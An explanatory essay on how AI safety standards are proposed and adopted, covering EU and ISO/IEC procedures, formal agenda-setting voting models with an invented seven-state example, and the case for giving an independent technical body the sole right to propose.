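# Who gets to propose AI safety standards: the design of standard-setting bodies and their control of the agenda

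## Who proposes, amends and adopts a safety standard

An AI safety standard is a written specification of how developers should build, test or manage AI systems to limit the harm they do. In most regimes, a technical body with a staff or committees of experts writes the text. An overseer, which may be a government, a council of states or an agency, decides whether the text takes effect, and governments decide how much legal weight it carries.

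Before the overseer votes, someone decides which proposals come to a vote and in what form. Political scientists call this agenda-setting power. A body that holds all of it has the sole right to propose, so nothing can pass unless that body has put it forward. As of December 2026, no AI body has such a right with binding effect. People who argue for or against creating one therefore draw on older regimes in European law, aviation, shipping, food, electricity, finance and horseracing, which resemble AI more closely in some respects than in others.

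### What a standard is, and how it gains force

HZN's *Standard*, an entry from the Croatian standards institute, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standard-making, compliance with a standard is "not compulsory". ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also treats standards as voluntary, and "technical regulations" as mandatory. A law could therefore require developers to "manage cyber risk" without telling them how, while a standard could describe the methods in detail without requiring anyone to use them.

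Standards also differ in purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) distinguishes standards that define terms, standards that describe how a firm should manage its processes, standards that set measurements or product tests, and standards that let systems connect with one another. Fort found that, as of 2024, standards bodies had worked mostly on AI terminology and had begun to move on to management processes. Work on measurement and testing, which matter a good deal for safety, lagged behind.

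A voluntary standard can acquire force in several ways, most directly when a law refers to it. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU office that investigates maladministration, the EU has since 1985 limited much of its product legislation to essential requirements and relied on standards for the detail. It does this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses them too. Under *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the practical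 effect as a shift in the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the firm falls short. A firm may still ignore the standard, but must then make its own case that it complies.

Market access can also push states to adopt a standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole states against minimum AI standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. No country would have a legal duty to join, but staying out would be expensive. World Trade Organization rules already create a weaker incentive by strongly encouraging members to base their own measures on international standards (WTO, *Technical barriers to trade*).

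Governments can also use procurement to influence which specifications firms follow. EU law lets the Commission identify IT specifications from outside the formal standards bodies, provided that the market has accepted them and a non-profit organisation developed them. Public buyers may then refer to these specifications in their tenders, and a firm that wants the contract has to meet them.

### The bodies that write standards

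Private consensus bodies have done most of the work on AI standards so far. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations whose members, national standards bodies and committees, have equal votes. They run a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and it drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

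Governments are the members of treaty organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), all part of the United Nations system. The ITU has sought a larger role in AI standards, but Fort reports complaints that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals. Fort also reports that some large US companies have dropped out.

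A government agency can write standards itself, whether or not it has the legal power to enforce them. The AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan founded in 2023 and 2024 had technical staff and worked on standards but had no regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The EU's AI Office, founded in the same period, does regulate.

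An industry self-regulator gets its funding and much of its expertise from the firms in the industry, and a public agency usually oversees it. Bodies of this kind regulate American stockbrokers and electricity companies, and plans for one covering frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, emerged in 2026.

### One imagined standard, from request to revision

Suppose someone wants a standard that requires developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether it can carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and to withhold it if it scores above a fixed threshold. The proposal has to go through a request, a draft, a vote, adoption by an overseer and, later, revision, and different people can control each step.

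In the EU, the European Commission may ask CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, specifying what it must cover and setting a deadline, once a committee of member-state representatives has examined the request. CEN and CENELEC then have a month to accept or refuse, and under a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation, only delegates of national standards bodies may make that decision. Either the Commission or the standards bodies can therefore stop the cyber test before drafting begins. This is gatekeeping, which means blocking change by declining to propose anything. The Commission lists requests for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and the security of AI systems, but they include no test of what a general-purpose model could do to other people's systems. Article 40 of the AI Act would allow a harmonised standard on that subject, but the Commission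 has so far preferred a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

The Commission also shapes the result by choosing what to request. ISO and IEC already had a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, when the Commission wanted one on quality management for the AI Act. The Commission judged that the existing standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act and asked for a new European text.

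ISO and IEC let more parties propose a project. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal can come from a national body, another committee, the committee's own secretariat, certain partner organisations, the management board or the chief executive. A firm that wants the cyber test would take the idea to its national member, which, ISO explains, would pass it on. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, promise experts. Votes against count only if they come with written reasons. Fort describes ISO and IEC as unable to set their own agenda because they wait for members' proposals. That is a fair description of practice, though the rules also allow their own management to propose projects.

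Drafting then settles most of what the test would mean, including which tasks count as a dangerous attack, whether the developer or an outsider runs the test, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and what score stops a release. At ISO, a working group decides these questions. National bodies appoint its members, but ISO says they act as independent experts, not as delegates. The proposer has an early advantage because ISO/IEC rules ask it to nominate the project leader and supply a first draft or at least an outline. Opponents can use delay, because a project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, barring one extension of up to a year.

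JTC 21's drafters come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and warn of problems early, but do not write the text.

ISO sends the draft to all its national members for three months of comment and voting. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Suppose that 30 participating members and 20 others vote on the cyber test, with no abstentions. At least 20 of the 30 must approve, and even then 13 negative votes among the 50 would defeat it. A final yes-or-no ballot follows under the same thresholds. If the text fails, it returns to the committee with the opponents' technical reasons. CEN's procedure is similar in outline. Standards Norway lists a three-month public enquiry, a weighted vote of national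 members and the withdrawal of conflicting national standards.

A yes-or-no ballot is an accept-or-reject rule, under which voters may accept or refuse a text but may not change it. A country that wants a lower threshold for the cyber test has to secure it earlier, at the comment stage. By the final ballot, its only alternative to the draft is the status quo, which is the rule, or absence of a rule, that stays in force if the proposal fails. Formal models of voting show how much a proposer can gain from limiting voters to these two options.

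A standard still has no legal force after it wins the vote. On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the AI Act, on quality management. The text was complete by then, but it became applicable as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission had published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

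The Commission checks whether a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements and must publish its reference if it does, but it cannot rewrite the text. When a member state or the European Parliament objects, the Commission may withhold, restrict or withdraw the reference, and may ask the standards body for a revision. Such a request resembles a remand, in which an overseer returns a proposal with reasons and leaves the rewriting to the technical body. Overseers elsewhere work under an accept-or-amend rule and could change the threshold in the cyber test themselves, though some would need a larger majority to do so. If the test were an ISO standard, each government would decide whether to put it into national law.

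Safety standards need revision as models improve, because a set of hacking tasks that was hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next. The AI Standards Hub notes that standards bodies generally review their standards at least every five years, and Fort adds that an ISO committee can start sooner if it chooses. In the EU, the delegates of national standards bodies alone decide whether to revise or withdraw a standard. The Commission can remove a standard's legal effect, but firms then have no presumption of conformity and no replacement text. A body with the sole right to propose revisions could keep an obsolete test in force by proposing nothing.

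### Shared and national interests

Who holds these powers matters partly because states want different tests. They differ because AI's harms cross borders, while much of the burden of preventing them falls on the state that acts. Trager and colleagues point out that people around the world can reach a model online, and that someone could release a biological agent designed with AI far from where it was designed. Economists call such effects of one state's choices on other states spillovers. Competition also pushes firms and states to take greater risks.

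When a state hosts the leading AI firms, strict testing delays its own companies' products. But if an untested model helps criminals shut down hospitals, many of those hospitals will be abroad. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, and assume that the host state bears the whole cost of testing.

| Rule | Cost to host state | Harm avoided in host state | Harm avoided elsewhere | Net result for host state | Net result for all |
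|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic test | 10 | 4 | 12 | −6 | +6 |
| Stricter test | 25 | 5 | 14 | −20 | −6 |

A state's national interest is what it prefers when it counts only its own costs and benefits. The host state therefore prefers no test, while the other states prefer the stricter test, since they gain 14 instead of 12 and bear none of the cost. The shared interest is what is best for all participating states together, including spillovers. The basic test serves it best, though no state ranks that test first. National governments can thus favour too much testing as well as too little, depending on who bears the cost.

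In real cases, customers abroad also lose when a useful model is delayed, and nobody can measure so precisely how much harm a test prevents. Governments that disagree about a standard may have different interests, or the same interests but different estimates of the risk.

### Four disputed points

Most of the argument over who should propose AI safety standards turns on four questions.

1. Does a sole proposer serve the shared interest or its own? A technical body may look past national borders in a way that governments do not. It also has a budget to protect and convictions of its own, and many of its experts may work for the firms that the standard would bind.
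2. What does a right to amend change? An overseer that can rewrite the cyber test has a remedy against a self-serving draft. It can also trade away a sound threshold to suit whichever states hold the votes.
3. Is the arrangement democratically legitimate? The dispute is current in Europe. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how standards bodies develop the AI Act's harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records.
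4. Can it keep pace with AI? Speed and legitimacy may pull against each other. Fort rates a club of like-minded states, the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy, and gives a globally inclusive body on the model of SC 42 the opposite marks. Those ratings are one analyst's judgement, from before any harmonised AI standard had taken effect.

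## How the power to propose shapes the result

The standard model of a yes-or-no vote comes from American school finance. In many localities in the 1970s, a school board or agency wrote a budget and residents could only approve or reject it. Economists usually assumed that majority voting would produce the budget preferred by the median voter, the person with as many voters wanting to spend more as wanting to spend less. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that somebody first has to propose that budget. When one body controls the agenda, voters can only choose between its proposal and the status quo.

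The model assumes that voters decide only how much to spend. Each voter has a preferred amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Everyone votes, and nobody trades votes. The proposer knows every voter's preferences and makes one proposal. The law fixes what happens if the proposal fails, and the proposer cannot change that. Finally, the model assumes that the proposer wants to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal did not mean this as an accusation, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that education deserves more money.

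### Seven states and one proposer

The same reasoning applies to the strictness of a safety standard. In an invented example, seven states vote on the cyberattack test described earlier, and a single number measures how strict it is. The states want strictness 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and "state 40" below means the state that wants 40. The status quo is 24. A technical body with the sole right to propose wants 70. Each state votes for any proposal at least as close to its preference as the status quo is.

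State 40 finds the status quo 16 points too lax, so it will accept a standard up to 16 points too strict, which puts its limit at 56. The same calculation for every state gives the following limits.

| State | Distance from the status quo of 24 | Strictest proposal it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 40 | 16 | 56 |
| 50 | 26 | 76 |
| 60 | 36 | 96 |
| 70 | 46 | 116 |

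Under an accept-or-reject rule with a simple majority, the body needs four votes. States 50, 60 and 70 would all accept 70. The fourth vote has to come from state 40, which refuses anything above 56, so the body proposes 56 and wins by four votes to three. State 40 is the pivotal voter, meaning that its support decides whether the proposal gets the required majority. It gains nothing from the new standard, which moves from 16 points too lax for it to 16 points too strict.

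If adoption takes five votes of seven, state 30 becomes pivotal and the strictest standard that can pass is 36. If it takes six, the body also needs state 20, which already finds 24 too strict and will accept nothing higher, so the standard stays at 24, as it does under unanimity. ISO's thresholds would produce the same deadlock if these seven were the only voters, because two votes against would exceed the limit of one quarter.

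If any state may offer amendments and a simple majority decides between them, the result is 40. States 10, 20, 30 and 40 prefer 40 to anything stricter, and states 40, 50, 60 and 70 prefer it to anything laxer, so no other text can win four votes against it. The states, their preferences and the required majority are the same in both cases, so the 16-point difference in the result comes from control of the agenda.

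### The status quo as a threat

The body could get 56 only because 56 is no further from state 40's position than the status quo of 24. If the existing standard lapses and the status quo falls to 0, state 40 is 40 points from the status quo and would accept anything up to 80. The body then proposes the 70 it wants and wins with the votes of states 40, 50, 60 and 70.

A body that wanted the strictest standard it could pass, like the spending-maximiser in Romer and Rosenthal's main model, would propose 80 instead of 70 and still win. All seven states would then prefer 70 to the standard they had just adopted. In a similar example from Romer and Rosenthal, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. If the old one is bad enough, voters approve a replacement so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. The condition of the old bridge should have little to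 do with the best size for the new one, but it determines how expensive a replacement the department can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal also consider a proposer that, like the body that wants 70, has a preferred level and stops there.

They prove that when the status quo is below the median voter's preference, lowering it further leads voters to approve a level that is higher, or at least no lower. Once the status quo reaches the median, a proposer who wants more cannot win any increase. In the example, no stricter standard can win a majority if the status quo is 40 or above.

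Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory in Oregon. School districts there had to hold a vote only if they wanted to spend more than a statutory amount, which depended on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. If the theory is right, districts with a low base in 1916 should later spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one, because their voters face a worse alternative if they reject the proposed budget. If voters could choose freely among budgets, the 1916 figure should make no difference.

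The argument also weakens the case for a popular way of controlling agencies. In the 1970s the US Congress was considering bills that would have required federal programmes to be justified from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could make agencies stronger. If a majority strongly opposed ending a programme, and the agency still wrote the proposal, the threat of a zero budget would help the agency. An expiry date on an AI safety standard would have the same effect if one body alone could propose the replacement. In the example, expiry raises the body's result from 56 to 70.

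A test that loses its value as models improve has the same effect as one with an expiry date. A body that wants 70 then has a reason to delay, because each year the states become more willing to accept whatever it proposes.

### Proposing nothing

Suppose instead that the body wants 10, perhaps because the firms that supply its experts find testing expensive. States 30 to 70 would vote down anything below 24, and any stricter standard would take the body further from its goal. It therefore proposes nothing, and 24 stands without a vote, although five of the seven states want a stricter standard and all five would accept any increase up to 36. Withholding a proposal in this way is called gatekeeping.

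The result also depends on the status quo. If the old standard lapses and strictness falls to 0, the body that wants 10 proposes 10. Every state accepts, since even state 10 prefers some test to none, and the body then proposes nothing more. Six of the seven states end up with a laxer standard than they want.

*Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) defines the term as the first mover's right to enforce the status quo alone. The paper compares several two-stage procedures and finds that another was better than gatekeeping on the Pareto criterion, meaning that it helped somebody and hurt nobody. It also surveys governmental institutions and finds that written rules granting a gatekeeping right are rare or nonexistent, although political scientists routinely include such rights in their models.

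This is a reason not to assume that the extreme case is typical. Many bodies can delay a proposal or make one unlikely, which is much weaker than being able to block it permanently. The same point also suggests a remedy for anyone designing an AI body. If any four states could propose their own text whenever the body failed to act, the body that wants 10 could not hold the standard at 24, and the states would move it to 40.

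### Amendments that are harder than acceptance

Some procedures let voters amend a proposal but require more votes to amend it than to accept it, which can give the proposer power over the result. Tsebelis (1994), in *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, called a proposer in this position a conditional agenda setter. He was writing about a European procedure of the time in which member states could accept certain texts by a qualified majority but could change them only unanimously. The argument assumes that voters back whichever outcome they prefer and that the proposer knows their preferences. The proposer must also find a text that enough voters prefer to the status quo and that too few of them can agree on how to change.

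Suppose five of the seven states can accept a proposal, but amending it takes all seven. The body that wants 70 proposes 36, and states 30 to 70 accept. States 10, 20 and 30 would agree only to lower the figure, and states 40 to 70 would agree only to raise it. No amendment gets seven votes, so 36 stands, just as it would if the states had no right to amend.

How much the right is worth depends on the number of votes needed to use it. Keep the status quo at 24, and let four votes be enough for acceptance:

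- If four states can amend, the result is 40, as before.
- If amending takes five, the body can safely propose 50. Five states would want to lower anything above that, but only four want to lower 50 itself.
- If amending takes six or seven, the body gets 56, because only five states want less than 56.

Making proposals easier to amend does not always help the states that want to change them. If four states can amend a proposal but five must vote to adopt it, states 40 to 70 could raise the body's proposal from 36 to 40. State 30 would then vote against the amended text, leaving only four votes in favour, and the standard would stay at 24. The four states do better by leaving the proposal at 36.

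The order of moves also matters, particularly who moves last. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, trace the power of committees in the US Congress to the sequence of proposing, amending and vetoing. They give special weight to the final stage, the conference at which the two chambers settle their differences. A technical body would have a similar last word if it could withdraw a text that the states had amended. Suppose the body wants a standard of 30 and proposes it, but a majority would like to amend it to 40. The body would withdraw the text, because 40 is 10 points from its goal and the status quo is only 6 points from it. Knowing this, the majority stops at 36, which is also 6 points away.

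### Which result is better

A simple way to compare the outcomes is to add up how far each one is from what each of the seven states wants. This counts every state equally and treats one point too strict as being as bad as one point too lax. It leaves out the body's own satisfaction.

| Situation | Result | Sum of distances from the seven states' preferences | Distance from a shared optimum of 55 |
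|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 24 | 148 | 31 |
| Body wants 10 and proposes nothing | 24 | 148 | 31 |
| Accept or reject, five of seven | 36 | 124 | 19 |
| Free amendment, simple majority | 40 | 120 | 15 |
| Accept or reject, simple majority | 56 | 148 | 1 |
| The same, with a status quo of 0 | 70 | 210 | 15 |

By this measure, 40 is the best result. Moving there from 24 would reduce the total by 28, from 148 to 120. If the body gets 56 adopted instead, the total stays at 148. States 50, 60 and 70 are better off by 20, 32 and 32 points, states 10, 20 and 30 are worse off by 32, 32 and 20, and state 40 is no better or worse off. The states as a group gain nothing, while the body's distance from its goal falls from 46 points to 14.

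This comparison assumes that each state's preference measures what is good for that state, and that adding up the distances from those preferences measures what is good for everyone. But national interests leave out spillovers, and counting them could move the best standard well above 40. If the best standard is 55, the body's 56 is only 1 point too strict, while the states' 40 is 15 points too lax. The vote that looked like exploitation would then correct for the states' neglect of spillovers.

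The body's 56 is closer to the shared optimum if that optimum is above 48, the midpoint between the two results, and free amendment's 40 is closer if it is below 48. The shared optimum could also be below 40 if some states want strict tests mainly because others would pay for them.

The body's aims matter just as much. A body that wants the shared optimum of 55 gets it by simple majority, whether the status quo is 24 or 0. A body that wants 70 lands close to the optimum when the status quo is 24, but only because state 40 blocks anything higher. With a status quo of 0 it overshoots by 15 points, which is as far off as the states would be if they wrote the standard themselves. A body that wants 10 leaves a status quo of 24 in place. The case for a sole right to propose therefore depends on how large the spillovers are and what the proposer wants, and no voting rule can settle either.

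A supermajority rule protects states against a bad proposer, but it also blocks a good one. If adoption takes five votes of seven, even the well-meaning body that wants 55 gets only 36.

### When the proposer knows more than the voters

The discussion so far has assumed that every state knows exactly what a given text would do. Real delegates may have little idea whether a test score separates dangerous models from harmless ones, while the technical body has people who can judge this. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in a 1987 paper on the US Congress that, in this situation, those voting on a text may want to give up their right to amend it.

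In their model, a legislature asks a committee for a bill. The effect of any law depends partly on a random factor that nobody knows at first, but the committee can discover it with some effort. The committee wants a somewhat different outcome from the legislature's median member, and both dislike unpredictable results. Before the committee starts work, the legislature chooses either an open rule, which lets it amend the bill freely, or a closed rule, which lets it only accept or reject the bill. Under an open rule, the legislature can use what the committee has learned to write the law it prefers, so the committee gains little from its research and may not do it. A closed rule lets the committee keep some of the benefit, which gives it more reason to do the research.

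A simplified version fits the seven states. Suppose no standard exists, so the status quo is 0 for certain. A text that aims at strictness 40 is equally likely to produce 20, 40 or 60. If the states write the text themselves by majority vote, they aim at 40, and the state that wants 40 ends up on average about 13 points from its goal. With that text, a technical body that wants 50 would end up on average about 17 points from its goal. The body could find out the size of the error, but doing the research would be as bad for it as ending up 12 points further from its goal.

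If the states can amend, they will use the findings to hit 40 exactly. The body would then be 10 points from its goal, an improvement of about 7, which is less than the research cost of 12, so it does no research. If the states can only accept or reject, the body can hit 50 exactly. This improves its position by about 17 points, so the research is worth doing. State 40 accepts the result because 50 is much closer to 40 than 0 is. State 40 does better by giving up the power to amend, since it ends up 10 points from its preference every time instead of 13 on average.

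The bargain works only if the body's aims are close to those of the pivotal voter. If the body wanted 70, state 40 would still vote yes, because 70 is closer to 40 than 0 is. But the standard would be 30 points from state 40's preference, and the state would have done better to write the standard itself without expert knowledge.

Laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 version, which has two experts with opposite biases. Participants playing the experts learned a number that determined the best policy, but the participant playing the legislature did not. Under the open rule, the legislature heard both experts and could choose any policy. Under the closed rule, it chose between one expert's proposal and a fixed status quo, and the other expert could only give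 advice.

The experts passed on useful information despite their biases, and they passed on less when the biases were larger, as Gilligan and Krehbiel had predicted. But Battaglini and colleagues found no evidence that the closed rule produced better-informed decisions, and the legislature did better under the open rule. Adding a second expert didn't help when the legislature was free to choose. The person playing the legislature tended to ignore both recommendations when they conflicted.

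This is evidence against the claim that an accept-or-reject vote draws out more information, but it leaves the central 1987 argument largely untested. The experiment gave experts their knowledge, so it could not show whether a closed rule makes them work harder. It also did not test a closed rule with a single expert, the arrangement closest to a sole right to propose.

Data from the US House of Representatives fit the theory somewhat better. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) reports that bills from sponsors with more extreme preferences were less likely to receive a closed rule. This pattern would be expected if legislators give up the right to amend mainly when they trust the proposer's aims, but the correlation could have other causes.

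Trust can fail even when both sides want nearly the same thing. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who alone knows which policies are workable and picks one, and an overseer who may be unable to evaluate it. The paper's example has eight workable policies. A policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the overseer, where x is random and averages 1, and about 86% of policies benefit both sides. The overseer can judge the proposal with probability one in four, and the proposer does not know whether she can.

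If an overseer who could not judge the proposal always said yes, the proposer would too often choose the policy that was best for him and bad for her. If she always said no, he would have no reason to overreach, and she would do better to say yes. In the only stable outcome, she accepts some of the time. With these numbers, the proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, but an overseer who cannot evaluate the proposal accepts only about 17% of the time. Overall, 34% of proposals pass. Both sides would be better off if someone drew one of the eight policies at random and put it to the vote. The proposer's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the overseer's from 0.10 to 1.03.

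More options can make outcomes worse because they give the proposer more room to choose selfishly. In the example, an overseer facing three or fewer workable policies does not need to reject proposals out of suspicion. Ali and colleagues also show that both sides can gain when the overseer is more likely to understand a proposal, mainly because more proposals pass. This is an argument for giving a technical body's overseer its own expert staff. If the body resists scrutiny to protect its independence, governments may reject sound standards.

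### Complications the example leaves out

A real standard settles many questions at once, and a proposer can trade one against another. Suppose adoption takes five votes, so state 30 is pivotal and the body can get a strictness of at most 36. The body then adds a clause that lets developers run the test themselves, which state 30 values as much as 10 points of strictness and the other states do not care about. State 30 will now accept anything up to 46. A sole proposer that controls the whole package and knows what each state wants can therefore do better than it could by proposing strictness alone.

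A proposer often will not know which proposals the overseer would veto. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that such a proposer may do best to offer a menu of options, and that the overseer then often gets exactly what it would have chosen for itself. Uncertainty can thus shift much of the proposer's advantage to the overseer. Ali and colleagues add that when the overseer cannot judge the options on a menu, a broad menu can help both sides, but a narrow one can make agreement less likely than a single proposal would.

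Standard-setting also goes on for years. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a proposer who exploits a series of votes. Repetition can help voters too. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) describes a party that rejects an offer it prefers to the status quo, because the rejection may persuade the proposer to make a better one. State 40 gains nothing from 56, so it loses little by refusing once, and the body might come back with 48. The tactic is riskier with a safety standard than with a budget if a dangerous model could appear between the two votes.

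The example also assumes that the standard binds states that lose the vote. When 56 passes, State 10 ends up 46 points from its preference, and if the standard is voluntary, that state can decline to put the text into national law. If a standard passes by four votes to three, the three losing states may ignore it, and most of the benefit disappears if those states host the developers whose models do harm abroad. A body that wants its standard to take effect everywhere may have to propose something closer to what the losing states would tolerate, even though it does not need their votes.

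Finally, there may be no single status quo, because each government goes back to its own law when an international proposal fails. State 70 may already require its developers to meet a strict test, while state 10 requires nothing. Apart from harm that comes from abroad, state 70 then has less to fear from a failed vote than the example suggests, so the body has less leverage over it.

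## The case for giving one independent technical body the sole right to propose

A body with the sole right to propose can move a standard away from what most governments want. Supporters accept this because they think governments negotiating over AI will often want the wrong standard, and that even governments that agree on the right one will struggle to write it and stand by it. Much of their reasoning comes from studies of European regulation and international organisations, which were not written about AI.

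### Harm abroad and scarce expertise

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, lists spillovers and competition between states among researchers' usual reasons for wanting international rules on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A state in that position has little reason to act alone, but when it negotiates a common standard, it still has a reason to press for the version that costs its own firms least. Staff who work for the standard-setting body as a whole do not have that reason.

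European food regulation raised the kind of concern that leads supporters to favor an independent body. In the 1990s, committees of member-state representatives helped the European Commission write food rules. After the crisis over mad cow disease (BSE), the European Parliament and members of the public worried that some states had used their seats to protect national economic interests at the expense of health. *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* (Majone, 2000) reports these concerns but does not show that they were correct.

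Majone also used medicines to argue for pooling expertise. From 1975, a company with approval for a drug in one European country could ask five others to recognise it. Their regulators had 120 days to approve or object. A European committee considered any objections, but the objecting regulator could overrule it. A 1983 reform cut the minimum number of countries to two, but national regulators kept objecting almost routinely. In 1993 the EU created a medicines agency, whose expert committees write one scientific opinion for the whole market. Majone called it the great success story of European regulation. National authorities supply the committee members, but he thought the members had grown more independent because they wanted an international reputation for good scientific work.

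The comparison with AI is imperfect. The medicines agency could judge applications against clinical testing methods that regulators already accepted, while Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's test results. They also cite the British AI safety institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The shortage of reliable methods makes shared technical staff more valuable, but it also makes it riskier to stop outsiders from proposing something better. Employing the best experts is not enough to justify making one body the only one allowed to propose.

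### Binding governments to their promises

Majone's argument about commitment comes closer to justifying an exclusive right. Elected governments hold power for a limited time, and a new majority can legitimately undo what the last one did. Politicians therefore tend to have short horizons and cannot easily make credible long-term promises. If firms expect a government to relax a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, they have less reason to invest in complying with it.

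Monetary policy is the standard example. A government may promise low inflation and later find a burst of inflation convenient. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody believes the promise. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government or the median voter does. The promise becomes believable because the central banker is less tempted to break it.

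Majone extended this reasoning to regulation. Governments usually choose agency heads partly for their commitment to the agency's purpose, such as clean air or competition, so the heads tend to care more about that purpose than the government does. Delegating to them works as a promise because the government gives up some of its power to change its mind.

Suppose the states have adopted the cyberattack test, and a leading company's new model fails it a few weeks before a foreign rival's release. The company's government wants a lower threshold, and several other governments whose firms expect the same trouble agree. If any state can propose, they can put the lower threshold to a vote at once, but if only the technical body can propose and it refuses, the old threshold stands. Gatekeeping, which frustrated the majority in the seven-state example, here prevents a majority from weakening a strict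 test under competitive pressure.

But the sole right to propose lets a technical body prevent changes to a standard without letting it make them. A central bank sets interest rates itself, whereas this body needs the overseer's votes for every improvement. Since an AI test becomes less effective as models improve, governments that want to escape it can refuse to update it.

The promise also depends on who controls the delegate. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, pointed out that delegation makes policy more credible only if the delegate does not share the government's temptations and the government cannot influence its decisions. The European Central Bank comes close to meeting these conditions, since governments can change its status, with minor exceptions, only by amending a treaty unanimously. An AI body whose head needs reappointment, and whose budget governments vote on, would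 be much easier to influence. A government that cannot keep its policy commitments may also fail to keep its commitment to leave the delegate alone.

The evidence that legislators delegate to make their commitments credible is mixed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation, separating powers delegated to the Commission for credibility from those delegated for efficiency. Legislators who wanted to bind themselves should have given the Commission more discretion. Franchino was surprised to find that legal constraints were generally more associated with the powers delegated for credibility.

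### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The closest design for AI is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence. Its drafters offer the text as an illustration and say they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

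The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would belong to a conference, which would set overall policy and adopt the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would supervise a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council but no vetoes. The other ten seats would go to elected members from different regions.

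The Technical Secretariat, through the Director-General, proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguard protocols. If the Council does not reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes, and the changes pass only with a majority of members present and voting. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, so six could approve a change if only ten were present and voting.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of the research that the treaty restricts. An urgent change lasts 30 days and then needs the Council's approval. Since the old rule returns if the Council refuses, this power lets the Secretariat act quickly but adds little to its bargaining strength. However, the draft does not prohibit reissuing a lapsed change, so a Director-General might try to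 keep one in force by reissuing it every month.

The draft also does not say that only the Secretariat may propose technical changes. Researchers, organisations and parties may request changes to the research restrictions, but the Secretariat's Research Controls division handles the requests. The Council can recommend revisions to the treaty's annexes, which the conference then adopts. Any state may propose an amendment to the main articles, though a third of the parties must support considering it and a single objection can defeat it. A state could perhaps use that route to seek a different training limit, since the numbers are in the main text. The Secretariat's right to propose everyday technical changes looks exclusive in practice, but a Council member could argue that nothing forbids proposing a rival text.

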